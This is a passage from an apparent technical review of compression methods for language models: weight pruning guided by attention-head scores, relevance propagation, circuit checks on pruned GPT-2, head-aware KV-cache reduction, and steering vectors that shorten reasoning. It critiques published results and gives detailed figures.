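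Stronger baselines also exist. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison omits SparseGPT, which adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for those it removes. *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026) describes Wanda++, which adds gradients computed within each layer. Wanda++ improves perplexity by up to 32% over Wanda and prunes a 7-billion-weight model in under 10 minutes on one H100. Scoring every head by exact ablation takes over an hour and a half on the same chip, by the previous section's estimate.

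### The collapse at 50% sparsity

When CAP removes half of Llama's weights, perplexity reaches 428 and the model answers almost nothing on GSM8K. Sheth and colleagues attribute this to CAP's coarse treatment of the MLPs. They argue that the threshold is so high that important MLP weights fall below it because their layer has a low average factor.

The formulas allow another explanation for CAP's collapse on Llama 3. CAP multiplies a weight's size by the head factor but leaves out the input activation that Wanda uses. Where the factors are close to 1, CAP does little more than delete the smallest weights, which badly damages some models. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* reports that pruning by size fails catastrophically on OPT-13B and Pythia-12B at only 20% sparsity. In tests by Hatefi and colleagues, pruning by size at 50% sparsity raised Llama-2-7B's perplexity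 from 5.5 to 16.1 and Llama-3-8B's from 6.1 to 206.8. CAP also breaks Llama 3 but leaves Mistral with a perplexity of 10.5, so the collapse may have as much to do with Llama 3 as with the MLP factors. One could test this by multiplying Wanda's score by the head factor, which would keep the activation, but the CAP paper doesn't do so.

Sheth and colleagues recommend their method for sparsities between 10% and 30%. They also tried it on a mixture-of-experts model, where it seemed to do worse than Wanda at every sparsity, though they give no numbers. They attribute this to the experts changing from token to token, so that a head may be essential with some experts and useless with others, and an average score hides the difference. Many of the largest current models use a mixture of experts.

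### Scoring by relevance propagation

Hatefi and colleagues also use an interpretability tool to score weights, but theirs covers the MLPs as thoroughly as the heads. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the model's output score and passes it backwards through the network. Each neuron *j* divides its relevance R*ⱼ* among its inputs in proportion to what each contributed:

R(*i* ← *j*) = (*aᵢ* × *wᵢⱼ* / *zⱼ*) × R*ⱼ*,

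where *aᵢ* is the activation of input *i*, *wᵢⱼ* is the weight that connects it to *j*, and *zⱼ* is the sum of all the contributions to *j*. The total relevance is the same at every layer. Since exactly one weight connects *i* to *j*, R(*i* ← *j*) also serves as the importance of that weight. One forward and one backward pass per example score every weight in the model.

They averaged the scores over 128 passages of web text, 2,048 tokens each, and zeroed the lower-scoring half of every row. Accuracy in the table is the average over seven sets of short-answer questions.

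| Model | Measure | Dense | Pruned by size | Wanda | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama (1.1B) | Perplexity | 7.98 | 24.42 | 11.52 | 11.85 |
| TinyLlama (1.1B) | Accuracy | 48.7 | 41.4 | 45.5 | 44.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | Perplexity | 5.48 | 16.13 | 6.94 | 7.14 |
| Llama-2-7B | Accuracy | 59.7 | 51.3 | 55.9 | 54.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | Perplexity | 6.13 | 206.82 | 9.86 | 9.82 |
| Llama-3-8B | Accuracy | 63.9 | 38.8 | 57.1 | 55.2 |

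Pruning by relevance score works much better than pruning by weight size, but Wanda is slightly ahead on every measure except perplexity on Llama-3-8B, where it ties with relevance scores. Hatefi and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that simple scores like Wanda's are highly effective for general compression.

The formula may explain why the extra effort gains so little. Wanda's score is also a weight times an activation. Relevance propagation adds the term *Rⱼ*/*zⱼ*, which describes how much neuron *j* matters to the final output. All the weights in one row feed the same neuron, so for any given token they share the same value of this term. When the engineer compares weights only within a row, the term can change which tokens count most, but it can't favor an important neuron's weights over those of an unimportant one. It ought to help more when the engineer ranks weights across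 the whole model. Hatefi and colleagues found this pattern when they looked for circuits in OPT-125M, a small model from Meta. Relevance scores worked best with a ranking across the whole model, and Wanda's worked best row by row.

Relevance propagation improves with more calibration data. With 8,192 passages, its perplexity on TinyLlama fell to 11.35, just below the 11.52 that Wanda reached with 128. But it takes about 5 seconds per passage, compared with 1 second for Wanda, so scoring takes more than 11 hours instead of about 2 minutes. It also needs about 60 GB of memory for a single passage, compared with 5 GB for Wanda.

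The method looks more useful for removing one behaviour than for general compression. Hatefi and colleagues scored each neuron in OPT-125M twice, on ordinary text and on 93 prompts that had drawn highly toxic replies, and removed neurons that mattered for those prompts but not for ordinary text. Removing 100 neurons, about 0.3% of those in the relevant layers, made the replies less toxic on average and left perplexity unchanged, but saved almost no compute. The individual replies they compare before and after pruning are to the same 93 prompts used to choose the neurons, so it is less clear how well the repair carries over to new prompts.

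### Capability-Guided Compression: a proposal and one test

*Capability-Guided Compression* (Gupta, 2026) proposes setting the pruning budget by what each component encodes. Gupta trains a sparse autoencoder on each head's output and computes a "capability density" from three things: how many learned features the head uses, how evenly it uses them, and how much the same features recur across different kinds of text. Heads with a high density would keep more of their weights. Gupta argues that a head whose features are spread over many directions has no redundant part to remove, so it should break at a lower sparsity than others.

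Gupta wants to avoid the sudden collapse that Ma and colleagues (2026), whom the paper cites, found in compressed models. They put the critical point at 30 to 45% sparsity for structured pruning and 55 to 65% for unstructured pruning. A method that spared the most fragile components might push those points further out. (On Llama 3, CAP had collapsed by 50%, which is below the range for unstructured pruning.)

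The theory assumes that pruning removes a component's weights at random, but practical methods choose weights by score and may avoid removing the ones that carry the features.

Gupta tested the idea on one small model, GPT-2 Medium, with 355 million weights. The results were:

- The density scores of its 384 heads were unrelated to their Wanda scores (a rank correlation of −0.054).
- Density was also unrelated to the damage from switching a head off. The rank correlation was −0.077, which chance alone could easily produce.
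- Pruning half the output weights of the heads with the density-based budget gave a perplexity of 27.87. A uniform budget did better, at 27.57, and the dense model scores 26.68.
- Turning the budget upside down, so that the densest heads lost the most, gave 27.86.

Gupta presents the first result as the paper's main finding and as evidence that density is a new kind of signal, but random numbers would also be unrelated to Wanda's scores. The ablation test could separate a signal from noise, and in that test density had no relation to damage. The upside-down budget did as well as the proposed one, which also suggests that density is noise.

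Gupta reports the failure openly and offers three reasons for it: GPT-2 Medium's heads are too alike, perplexity misses losses in reasoning, and the autoencoders were trained on only 65,536 tokens. The third reason seems likely, since serious autoencoders are trained on hundreds of millions of tokens. The paper expects gains on larger models but doesn't demonstrate them.

### Why engineers don't simply delete the heads

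Structured pruning would avoid the problem of scattered zeros. Sheth and colleagues tried a version of CAP that removed whole heads by score and found it brittle, although the 2019 results make structured pruning look easy. When the ranking wrongly selected a few important heads for removal, perplexity and accuracy got sharply worse, though the paper gives no figures. This is probably because structured pruning deletes a wrongly scored head entirely, while weight-level pruning leaves its largest weights, so the head still works in a weakened form.

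Grouped-query attention makes deletion harder still, because Llama-3-8B's KV cache shrinks only when all four query heads in a group are deleted. A group can therefore be deleted safely only if none of its heads is important. If 20% of heads were important and scattered at random, 80% of heads could be deleted individually, but only about 41% of groups (0.8⁴) would contain no important head. In practice, somewhat more groups can be deleted, because Llama's important heads cluster in a few layers.

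Deleting single query heads saves little. Each deletion removes about a million weights, so removing a fifth of Llama-3-8B's 1,024 heads shrinks the model by less than 3%. CAP's published formula is also hard to apply to single heads in this model. It divides the key and value matrices into as many blocks as there are query heads, but Llama-3-8B has only a quarter as many key-value heads. Sheth and colleagues don't explain which query head's factor applies to a key that four of them share.

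Deleting entire attention blocks avoids these difficulties because it also removes the layer's keys and values. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) removed up to 16 attention blocks, one at a time, from each of five models with 32 or 36 layers. They scored each block by comparing its input with its output and removed those that changed their input least. With eight blocks removed, accuracy fell by 7 points or less in 39 of 40 combinations of model and question set, and by 13 points in the other. On Llama-3-8B, it fell by less than 3 points on all eight sets, and the cache shrank by a quarter.

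That looks much better than the pruning results above, but the tasks were easier. They were multiple-choice questions, yes-or-no questions, sentiment and simple inference, with no maths or long documents. Some of the models could also barely do the task before any blocks were removed. Llama-2-7B scored 49% on SST-2, a sentiment test with two possible answers, and stayed at 49% however many blocks it lost. Removing MLP blocks does much more damage. Tropeano and colleagues cite an experiment by He and colleagues in which removing eight attention blocks from Mistral lowered average accuracy from 70.3% to 69.7%, while removing eight MLP blocks lowered it to 53.4%.

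### Checking a pruned model against a known circuit

A benchmark score can't show whether a pruned model still computes its answers the way it did before pruning. Researchers can check this for one task in GPT-2 small, because Wang and colleagues mapped the 26 attention heads the model uses to choose "Mary" over "John". Faumi and Sumanathilaka used that map to examine pruned copies of the model.

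They made 12 pruned copies of the model by removing 30%, 50% or 70% of either the heads or the neurons, chosen by size or at random, and did not retrain them. They measured a head's size by the norm of its query weights and a neuron's by the norm of its input weights. They tested each copy on 300 sentences and measured its perplexity on simple children's stories. They also calculated how much each class of heads directly adds to the final score gap between the two names, with positive values favoring Mary and negative values favoring John.

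One way pruning can fail is by removing the circuit. Cutting the half of the heads with the smallest query weights deleted all the late heads that write the answer. The model then picked the right name 45.7% of the time, which is close to chance.

In the other kind, the circuit stays in place but its effect is reversed. Faumi and Sumanathilaka removed 30% of the neurons by size and no heads, so all 26 circuit heads kept their weights. But the Name Movers, which normally copy "Mary" to the output, now favoured "John". One put 65% of its attention on John and 5% on Mary. The model chose the right name only 17.7% of the time, the worst result of the 12 copies.

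| | Dense model | 50% of heads removed by size | 30% of neurons removed by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct name | 94.8% | 45.7% | 17.7% |
| Score gap, Mary minus John | +2.94 | −0.20 | −2.48 |
| Contribution of Name Movers | +3.58 | 0 | −1.10 |
| Circuit heads | All 26 present | Output heads gone | All 26 present |
| Perplexity | 11.5 | 41.2 | 74.6 |

According to Faumi and Sumanathilaka, the heads read a residual stream that the MLPs help to write, so when some MLP neurons are missing, the heads still copy a name but get the wrong information about which one. The S-Inhibition heads, which normally steer attention away from John, kept only 21% of their direct contribution, which fits this explanation.

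This model would pass a check that the heads are still there. The rise in perplexity from 11.5 to 74.6 clearly shows damage, but perplexity ranks the copies wrongly. Removing 30% of heads at random gives a perplexity of 140, almost twice as high, yet that copy gets 36.4% of the names right and its score gap is much less negative. Average statistics on how widely the heads spread their attention look close to normal in the reversed model, because they don't record which word the heads attend to.

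Accuracy on the task reveals the reversal. Faumi and Sumanathilaka write that accuracy hides it, but the gap in their own results, 17.7% against 94.8%, is easy to see, and a score well below 50% on a choice between two names is a sign of systematic error. The risk is that a reversal goes unnoticed in a behaviour nobody tests. An engineer who checks a pruned model only on maths and science questions could miss a reversed circuit for keeping track of names.

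Testing at a single sparsity can also mislead. As Faumi and Sumanathilaka removed more neurons by size, the share of right answers rose from 17.7% at 30% sparsity to 33.7% at 50% and 42.2% at 70%. The heavily pruned copies were losing any preference between the names and moving towards chance accuracy, while their perplexity climbed to 18,934.

The cause of the reversal is less certain than the reversal itself, because the paper contradicts itself about which neurons were removed. It describes the experiment as removing the lowest-scoring neurons, but explains the result by saying that pruning removed the largest neurons, which carry information about names and positions. If the description is right, the explanation fails, and an engineer can't tell whether to protect large neurons or small ones.

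The comparison with random pruning has another flaw. Pruning by size ranked the neurons of the whole model together, so it could empty some layers and spare others, while random pruning removed the same share from each layer. Part of the difference in their results may come from how they spread the cuts across layers rather than from neuron size.

The pattern was different for a second circuit, which GPT-2 small uses to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. This circuit relies mainly on MLPs. Removing 30% of neurons by size cut accuracy from 94.0% to 0.2%, while removing 30% of heads by size left it at 66.1%. On the names task, head pruning removed the circuit and neuron pruning reversed it, so neither kind of component is always safer to cut.

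GPT-2 small has 117 million weights, and larger models have more backup heads and spread computation more widely. Faumi and Sumanathilaka also used crude scores and did not retrain the model, though retraining might have repaired some of the damage. They describe the two failures as hypotheses to test on other circuits. Such tests are hard to run on a current model because few of its circuits have been mapped as completely as this one.

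### Explanations and confidence after pruning

Even when accuracy holds up, pruning can change how reliable a model's stated confidence and the explanations of its answers are. Tropeano and colleagues measured both kinds of reliability in the models they had pruned by removing attention blocks.

They generated explanations with LIME and Kernel SHAP, which estimate which input words a prediction depends on by changing the input and watching the output. To test whether an explanation was faithful, they deleted the words it ranked highest and measured how far the model's confidence in its answer fell, averaged over deletions of the top 10% to 50% of tokens. A large fall means the model depended on those words. They also ran the reverse test, keeping only the top words.

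On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, removing eight attention blocks from Llama-2-7B lowered accuracy from 77.7% to 76.5%. The average fall in confidence shrank from 0.28 to 0.11, so the words LIME picked out mattered much less to the answer. Removing one block from Llama-3-8B left its BoolQ accuracy at 82% but cut the faithfulness score from 0.38 to 0.09. With four blocks removed, the score was 0.34. It is therefore unsafe to assume that a small cut does little harm.

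Tropeano and colleagues point out that the measure depends on the model's confidence. Pruning tends to lower confidence in general, so part of the fall may have nothing to do with the explanations. However, the explanations matched the words that human readers marked as relevant about as well after pruning as before.

Calibration describes whether confidence matches accuracy. Tropeano and colleagues sorted the answers into 10 bins by confidence and computed the expected calibration error:

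ECE = Σ (*nₗ*/*n*) × |accuracy*ₗ* − confidence*ₗ*|, summed over the bins *l*,

where *nₗ* is the number of answers in bin *l* and *n* the total. A model that is 90% sure of a group of answers and gets 70% of them right has an error of 0.2 in that bin. For Mistral and the Llama models, the error generally grew as blocks were removed, and it sometimes moved sharply while accuracy barely changed. For the Qwen models it fell on sentiment tasks. Tropeano and colleagues suggest that both confidence and accuracy dropped there, which can narrow the gap between them without making the model any better.

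These results come from removing whole attention blocks, and they may not apply to weight-level methods like CAP. They matter most where software acts on a model's confidence, for example by passing questions it is unsure about to a larger model or to a person. An engineer who prunes such a model should set the confidence threshold again afterwards, even if the benchmark scores haven't changed.

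## Shrinking the memory of long inputs by the role of each attention head

Engineers can also save memory without deleting any weights, by shrinking the KV cache, which holds what each attention head stores about the input. In Llama 3.1 8B, the cache takes up slightly more memory than the weights when the input is 131,072 tokens, the longest the model accepts. Several methods shrink the cache using the interpretability finding that a small share of heads fetch information from far back in the input, while most attend to recent text.

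### Finding the heads that fetch distant text

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, found these heads with a needle-in-a-haystack test. They hid a sentence in a long, unrelated text and asked the model about it. One hidden sentence was that the best way to spend a sunny day in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park. They checked that the model could not answer from memory, so a correct answer had to come from the text.

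As the model writes its answer, each head gives its largest share of attention to one earlier token. The head scores a hit if that token lies inside the needle and is the same token the model is writing. Then

retrieval score = needle tokens the head hits / all tokens in the needle.

A head that hits 9 tokens of a 10-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 tests per model, using three needles, 20 text lengths from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and ten positions in each text. They called a head a retrieval head if it averaged above 0.1. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) still uses this type of score.

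In every model examined, from the Llama, Mistral, Yi and Qwen families, only 3 to 6% of heads passed the threshold for a retrieval head, and 45 to 73% scored zero. Fine-tuned versions of a model had nearly the same retrieval heads as the original (a correlation above 0.8), so one search for these heads can be used for a whole family. The correlation between families was below 0.1.

The heads were also necessary for the needle test. When Wu and colleagues switched off the top 50, about 5% of the total, every model's score fell below 50, while switching off 50 random heads did much less damage. With only some of the retrieval heads off, a model might mention the sandwich but leave out the park, and with all of them off, it made up an answer such as visiting the Golden Gate Bridge.

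Retrieval heads also matter for reasoning. Switching them off barely affected Mistral-7B's performance on maths and knowledge questions when it answered directly, but greatly reduced its performance when it wrote out its reasoning first, because written reasoning keeps referring back to the question. A cache method that mislabels these heads could therefore harm reasoning as well as document search.

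### A full cache for a few heads

Tang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *RazorAttention*, turned the finding into a compression procedure at Huawei, the Chinese technology company. It needs no training:

1. Feed the model 2,500 random tokens, repeated four times. Random text has no meaning to follow, so a head that looks far back is probably matching tokens.
2. Give each head two scores: the attention it pays to the earlier copy of the current token (the echo score), and the attention it pays to the token that came right after that copy (the induction score).
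3. Label the top 14% by induction score and the top 1% by echo score as retrieval heads. They keep the keys and values of every token.
4. For every other head, keep the first four tokens, which act as attention sinks, and the most recent fifth of the input or the last 4,000 tokens, whichever is longer.
5. Average the keys of the dropped tokens into one key and their values into one value. When the head computes attention, this "compensation token" counts as many times as there were dropped tokens.

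To check that the labels mattered, Tang and colleagues cut the cache of most heads to the last 4,000 tokens and varied which heads kept their full cache. On a set of questions about long documents, the model scored 46.9% when all heads kept their full cache and 45.5% when only the retrieval heads did. When randomly chosen heads kept theirs instead, it scored 40.7%, no better than the 40.8% it scored when none did.

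Llama 3.1 8B's key-value cache takes 128 KiB per token (32 layers × 8 key-value heads × 128 numbers × 2 for key and value × 2 bytes). At 131,072 tokens, the cache takes 16 GiB, or 64 MiB for each of the model's 256 key-value heads. Cutting it by 70% leaves 4.8 GiB. An 80 GB chip that also holds the weights can fit three full caches or twelve of the smaller ones.

Tang and colleagues claim to cut the cache by over 70%, but their published settings cut it by 68%. Retrieval heads, which are 15% of the total, keep all the text and the other heads keep a fifth, so the cache shrinks to 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 32% of its original size. The cut is smaller for inputs under 20,000 tokens, because the other heads keep at least 4,000 tokens, which is more than a fifth of such inputs.

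### Shared keys and values

Grouped-query attention reduces the saving for the same reason it makes heads hard to delete. Tang and colleagues keep a group's shared cache if any of its four query heads is a retrieval head. If the 15% of heads that are retrieval heads were scattered at random, 48% of groups (1 − 0.85⁴) would contain at least one, and the cache in the example above would be 9.3 GiB instead of 5.1 GiB.

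This weakens one of the paper's results. Tang and colleagues report that on LongBench, a set of long-document tasks, Llama-3-8B scored 34.9 with their method and 35.4 with a full cache, and they describe the compression as threefold. But that model accepts only about 8,000 tokens, so with a 4,000-token minimum, the settings cut its cache by at most 43%, and by about 27% if the retrieval heads are scattered. The evidence is better for models without shared keys, such as Qwen1.5-7B, which found the needle 86.6% of the time with the method and 87.1% without it.

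Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DuoAttention*, avoid the problem by scoring the shared key-value heads directly. They define a retrieval head as one whose restriction to the first and most recent tokens significantly changes the model's output, wherever the head happens to attend. Each key-value head gets a gate α between 0 and 1, and during a short training run its output is

α × (attention over everything) + (1 − α) × (attention over the first and recent tokens only).

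Training adjusts the gates and leaves the model's weights frozen. The loss is the squared difference between the final internal states of the gated and original models, plus 0.05 times the sum of all the gates. The second term pushes gates towards zero unless closing them changes the output. Xiao and colleagues hid ten random 32-word passkeys in long texts and measured the difference only where the model recites them, because it can guess most words in ordinary text from nearby context. Training takes 2,000 steps, or a few hours on eight A100 chips. The engineer then ranks the heads by gate value and keeps a full cache for the share with the highest values.

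Xiao and colleagues kept a full cache for 25% of heads in Llama-2-7B, which has no shared keys, and for 50% in Llama-3-8B. Both shares are far above the 5% that Wu and colleagues counted. Wu and colleagues' copying test counts a head only if its top attention falls on the exact token being written, so it misses heads that use distant text in other ways. On Llama 3.1 8B, a full cache for half of the key-value heads takes 8 GiB, and keeping 320 tokens for each of the other heads adds only about 20 MiB.

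| Largest measured gain | Llama-2-7B, no shared keys | Llama-3-8B, shared keys |
|---|---|---|
| Memory while writing | 2.55× less | 1.67× less |
| Speed of writing | 2.18× faster | 1.50× faster |
| Speed of reading the prompt | 1.73× faster | 1.63× faster |

Speed improves less than the size of the cache suggests, because the chip still has to read the weights at every step.

Xiao and colleagues also fitted 3.3 million tokens on a single 80 GB chip, 6.4 times as many as before. Most of that gain came from storing each cached number in 4 bits instead of 16, which shrinks the cache fourfold regardless of head roles. Dropping old tokens from half the heads halves it again.

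### Finer budgets

Both methods sort heads into two classes. Fu, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Heads Matter*, proposed HeadKV, which gives each head its own budget. Every head starts with the same number of cache entries *b*, and all heads put a fraction 1/β of it into a shared pool. The pool is then divided in proportion to each head's importance:

entries for head *h* = *b* − *b*/β + S(*h*) × (*b*/β) × (number of heads),

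where S(*h*) is the head's share of the total importance. With *b* = 128, β = 2 and 1,024 heads, each head keeps 64 entries and the pool holds 65,536. A head with 1% of the total importance gets another 655.

Fu and colleagues also changed the test used to score the heads. Their needle gives John's and Mary's ages and favorite things, and the question asks for the younger one's favorite thing. A head's score counts all the attention it gives to the right answer, even if the token it attends to most is elsewhere. With 128 entries per head, the new scores raised Llama-3-8B's average on six question-answering tasks from 30.4 to 32.0, and Mistral-7B's from 31.0 to 31.4.

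Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *REAL*, added a penalty for attention to the wrong places. One of their needles gives the prices and operating systems of two laptops, and the question asks what runs on the cheaper one. They measure a head's attention to the evidence for the right answer (W_R), to misleading text related to the question (W_B, for bias), and to unrelated sentences that merely look similar (W_D, for distraction). Then

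RA = W_R / (W_R + W_D), LC = W_R / (W_R + W_B), and score = 2 × RA × LC / (RA + LC).

A head scores high only if it avoids both kinds of error. The head scores carry information, since REAL with 64 entries per head kept about 90% of the full-cache score on tasks that teach by example, compared with 46% when Li and colleagues assigned the head scores at random.

Li and colleagues' headline claim is weaker. They report that on LongBench v2, a harder benchmark, REAL with 128 entries matches the strongest earlier method with 4,096, a 32-fold saving. But each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%, and the 123-billion-weight Mistral model they used scored only 31.2% with its full cache. With about six points between guessing and the full model, two methods can easily tie.

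Shang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Distance-KV* that the same head can retrieve well from one distance and poorly from another. In Llama 3.1 8B, one head in layer 2 worked better at short range and one in layer 21 worked better at long range. They divided the input into blocks of 128 tokens, counting back from the end, and trained a gate for each pair of query head and block, about a million in all. The final pattern keeps 20% of the pairs, plus the first 128 and last 1,024 tokens for every head.

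The shared keys again increase memory use, because the model stores a block if any of the four query heads needs it. If the heads' choices were independent, the model would keep 59% of the cache. Shang and colleagues measured a cache of 5.41 GiB at 128,000 tokens, 34.6% of the full size, so the heads in a group mostly need the same blocks. The model generated text 1.66 times as fast as with the full cache.

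To test whether distance matters, the researchers shuffled which blocks each head kept without changing how many. The average score on RULER, a set of long-context tests, fell from 63.7 to 54.7. A version that made one decision per head for all distances scored 44.5 at the same cache size.

### Against methods that ignore head roles

For a fair comparison, Fu and colleagues gave every method the same amount of cache. They used Llama-3-8B and inputs that averaged 8,683 tokens. SnapKV keeps the entries that the last few tokens of the prompt attend to most. PyramidKV gives lower layers more space, and Ada-SnapKV moves space between the heads of a layer according to how concentrated their attention is.

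| Method | Uses retrieval scores | Score, 128 entries per head | Score, 1,024 entries per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cache | No | 32.9 | 32.9 |
| SnapKV | No | 26.4 | 31.7 |
| PyramidKV | No | 26.2 | 31.5 |
| Ada-SnapKV | No | 28.5 | 32.3 |
| HeadKV, copying test | Yes | 30.4 | 32.7 |
| HeadKV, reasoning test | Yes | 32.0 | 33.0 |

Using head scores beats the best alternative by 3.5 points with 128 entries, which is 1.5% of the cache, and by 0.6 points with 1,024 entries. Fu and colleagues tried eight values of β and reported the best result, an advantage the other methods did not have.

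In all of these results, HeadKV and the three baselines choose what to keep after seeing the question. They can discard 98% of a document because they use the question to pick out the 2% the answer needs. If the user then asks about something else, the text needed to answer may be gone. Tang and colleagues asked two questions about one 8,000-token document, and SnapKV answered the first but failed the second. A service that reads a document once and answers many questions about it needs a method that chooses what to keep without the question, like RazorAttention, DuoAttention or Distance-KV.

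The savings are much smaller without the question. Xiao and colleagues compared methods on Llama-3-70B with the cache cut to half its full size. On MBPP, a set of programming problems, the full cache scored 47.9% and DuoAttention 47.1%, while H2O and TOVA, which keep the tokens that get the most attention, scored 32.1% and 36.1%. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, all three methods came within 0.3 points of the full cache, so the comparison depends heavily on the benchmark.

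Shang and colleagues ran a later comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, but the cache sizes were not equal. MoA searches for a separate attention rule for each head, while StreamingLLM keeps only the first and most recent tokens for all heads.

| Method | Share of cache kept at 128,000 tokens | LongBench | RULER at 128,000 tokens | SCBench, many questions on one text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 100% | 47.5 | 74.0 | 49.8 |
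| DuoAttention | 50% | 46.9 | 67.1 | 40.0 |
| MoA | 50% | 43.9 | 48.5 | 27.4 |
| Distance-KV | 35% | 47.3 | 71.6 | 41.0 |
| StreamingLLM | 1% | 27.9 | 9.4 | 14.8 |

Distance-KV beats DuoAttention while using less cache, which is the most useful result here. The gap to StreamingLLM shows little about head roles, because StreamingLLM used almost no cache.

The paper's largest gain over the best competing method, 9.3 points on RULER, comes from Qwen2.5-7B, where the full-cache run looks faulty. That run scored 24.7, while Distance-KV scored 69.2. Shang and colleagues also report a 5.8-fold speed-up from a 52% cut, which could account for a factor of two at most. The Llama results are safer to rely on.

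### Where the methods fail

Compression hurts most when the model has to pick one record out of many similar ones. On SCBench, Distance-KV lowered Llama's accuracy at looking up values by key from 80.4% to 56.8%, and at finding a string from its beginning and end from 41.6% to 20.8%. Scores fell less on ordinary questions that draw on several documents, averaging 41.1 against 41.9 for the full cache. On MuSiQue, where each answer requires several linked facts, the score fell from 32.9 to 30.2 with Distance-KV and to 28.2 with DuoAttention. But on RULER's variable-tracking task, Distance-KV scored higher than the full cache, 70 against 57.

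Distance-KV compresses the prompt once but then stores every token the model writes, so a model that reasons for 50,000 tokens fills the cache again. Yang and Shen (2026), in *Adaptive Mass-Segmented KV Compression for Long-Form Reasoning*, studied methods that keep deleting tokens while the model writes. These tend to delete whole stretches of reasoning, after which the model may change the terms of the problem, abandon correct intermediate results or repeat itself. Yang and Shen divided the text into segments and guaranteed each some space in the cache. On 500 maths problems, this raised the accuracy of TOVA, one of the token-deleting methods, by 7.2 points with a cache of 256 tokens. Their approach works within each head and ignores the head's role, so for reasoning models, which parts of the text are kept may matter as much as which heads keep them.

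It is also unclear how much time the methods save before the first token appears. Xiao and colleagues report that the model reads the prompt faster because their method drops old tokens during reading. Li and colleagues measured a slowdown on Mistral-7B, where the first token took 4.45 seconds with a full cache, 5.23 with DuoAttention and 4.63 with REAL. The two teams used different input lengths and software, which may explain the difference. Distance-KV builds the full cache before cutting it, so the chip still needs room for all 16 GiB at the start.

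Newer architectures leave less memory to save. In the latent attention of DeepSeek-V3, all the heads of a layer read from one compressed store, so a single retrieval head could force the layer to keep every token. Llama 3 has a milder form of this problem because its heads share a cache in groups of four. Sparse attention limits which earlier tokens a model reads, and linear attention replaces the growing cache with a summary of fixed size, so a model built with either already has much of the same saving. Xiao and colleagues wrote in 2024 that linear attention tended to do worse on long inputs, but that judgement is two years old. Distance-KV, published in September 2026, was tested only on models from 2023 and 2024 and only against other ways of cutting the cache. Its results therefore don't show whether a head-by-head cut on an older design still beats a newer design.

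There is little evidence of commercial use. The speed and memory tests ran on single chips, an A100 for DuoAttention and an H100 handling one request at a time for Distance-KV. Yang and Shen state that their segment method is compatible with vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, but compatibility does not show that anyone has deployed it, and the method does not use head roles. Most of the teams have published their code, so a company could be using one of these methods without announcing it.

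## Shortening a model's reasoning with steering vectors

A smaller cache makes each token cheaper but doesn't reduce how many tokens a model writes, and reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write the most. After reaching the right answer, they often check it again or try another method, which researchers call overthinking.

### Directions for backtracking and length

*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) compared five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with five ordinary models on 100 tasks. The reasoning models wrote almost twice as many sentences, 27.6 against 14.4, and spent more of them on backtracking (dropping one approach for another) and on expressing doubt. For each behaviour, the researchers averaged the residual-stream activations over the passages that showed it and subtracted the average over the whole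 dataset. Adding the backtracking vector at a layer chosen by attribution patching made models with 1.5, 8 and 14 billion weights backtrack more on 50 new tasks, and subtracting it made them backtrack less.

Reasoning length also corresponds to a direction in a model's activations. In *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fitted a linear formula that uses the activations at the start of reasoning to predict how many reasoning tokens the model will write. Predicted and actual lengths had a correlation above 0.8 for models of 1.5 to 32 billion weights. The correlation alone proves little, since a formula that detects hard questions would also predict long answers. For better evidence, they computed a vector from the difference between activations on hard and easy questions. Subtracting a fraction of this vector shortened the reasoning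 without changing the length of the final answer. It worked mainly by raising the score of the token that ends the reasoning.

These findings are why the technique counts as interpretability even under the stricter test, which asks whether a method depends on knowing what some part of the model does. (A steering vector can also carry a skill that a model learned in training, which is a different use.)

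### The procedure

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, built the version that later work uses as its baseline. An engineer needs white-box access and follows five steps:

1. Run the model on 1,000 maths problems and split each chain of reasoning into steps at the blank lines.
2. Label the steps by keyword. "Wait" or "verify" marks a reflection, "Alternatively" or "another approach" marks a change of method, and everything else counts as execution, meaning ordinary work on the problem.
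3. Record the activation at the blank line of each step, in one layer.
4. Average the activations of the execution steps and subtract the average of all the others: *S* = mean(execution) − mean(reflection and change of method).
5. While the model writes, replace the activation *h* at every blank line with *h*′ = *h* + α × *S*, where α sets the strength.

Chen and colleagues tried several layers and steering strengths. Middle-to-late layers worked best, and they used layer 20 for the smaller models and layer 55 for a 32-billion-parameter model, with a strength of α = 1.

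Adding a steering vector leaves the weights unchanged and takes almost no extra computation. On 50 problems from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition questions, steering a 7-billion-weight model cut the average output from 3,522 tokens to 2,509 and the time per answer from 94.6 seconds to 63.5. A chip running all day would answer 913 questions without steering and 1,361 with it, or 1.49 times as many. The reduction in tokens accounts for a factor of 1.40, and the rest comes from a shorter cache, which makes each token faster to generate. A commercial server handles many users at once, so its factor would differ.

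### How much of SEAL's gain is real

Chen and colleagues compared SEAL with a word penalty, which lowers the scores of words such as "wait" and "alternatively" and requires no knowledge of the model's internals. Each cell gives accuracy on MATH-500 in percent, then the average number of tokens.

| Model | Decoding | Unsteered | Word penalty | SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled, 1.5B | Greedy | 67.0 / 4,526 | 76.6 / 3,340 | 78.0 / 3,154 |
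| R1-distilled, 1.5B | Sampling | 79.9 / 4,021 | 80.3 / 3,218 | 81.6 / 2,976 |
| R1-distilled, 7B | Greedy | 85.8 / 3,389 | 87.4 / 2,807 | 89.4 / 2,661 |
| R1-distilled, 7B | Sampling | 89.7 / 3,334 | 90.3 / 2,831 | 91.3 / 2,695 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Greedy | 90.4 / 2,113 | 89.4 / 1,966 | 91.0 / 1,716 |
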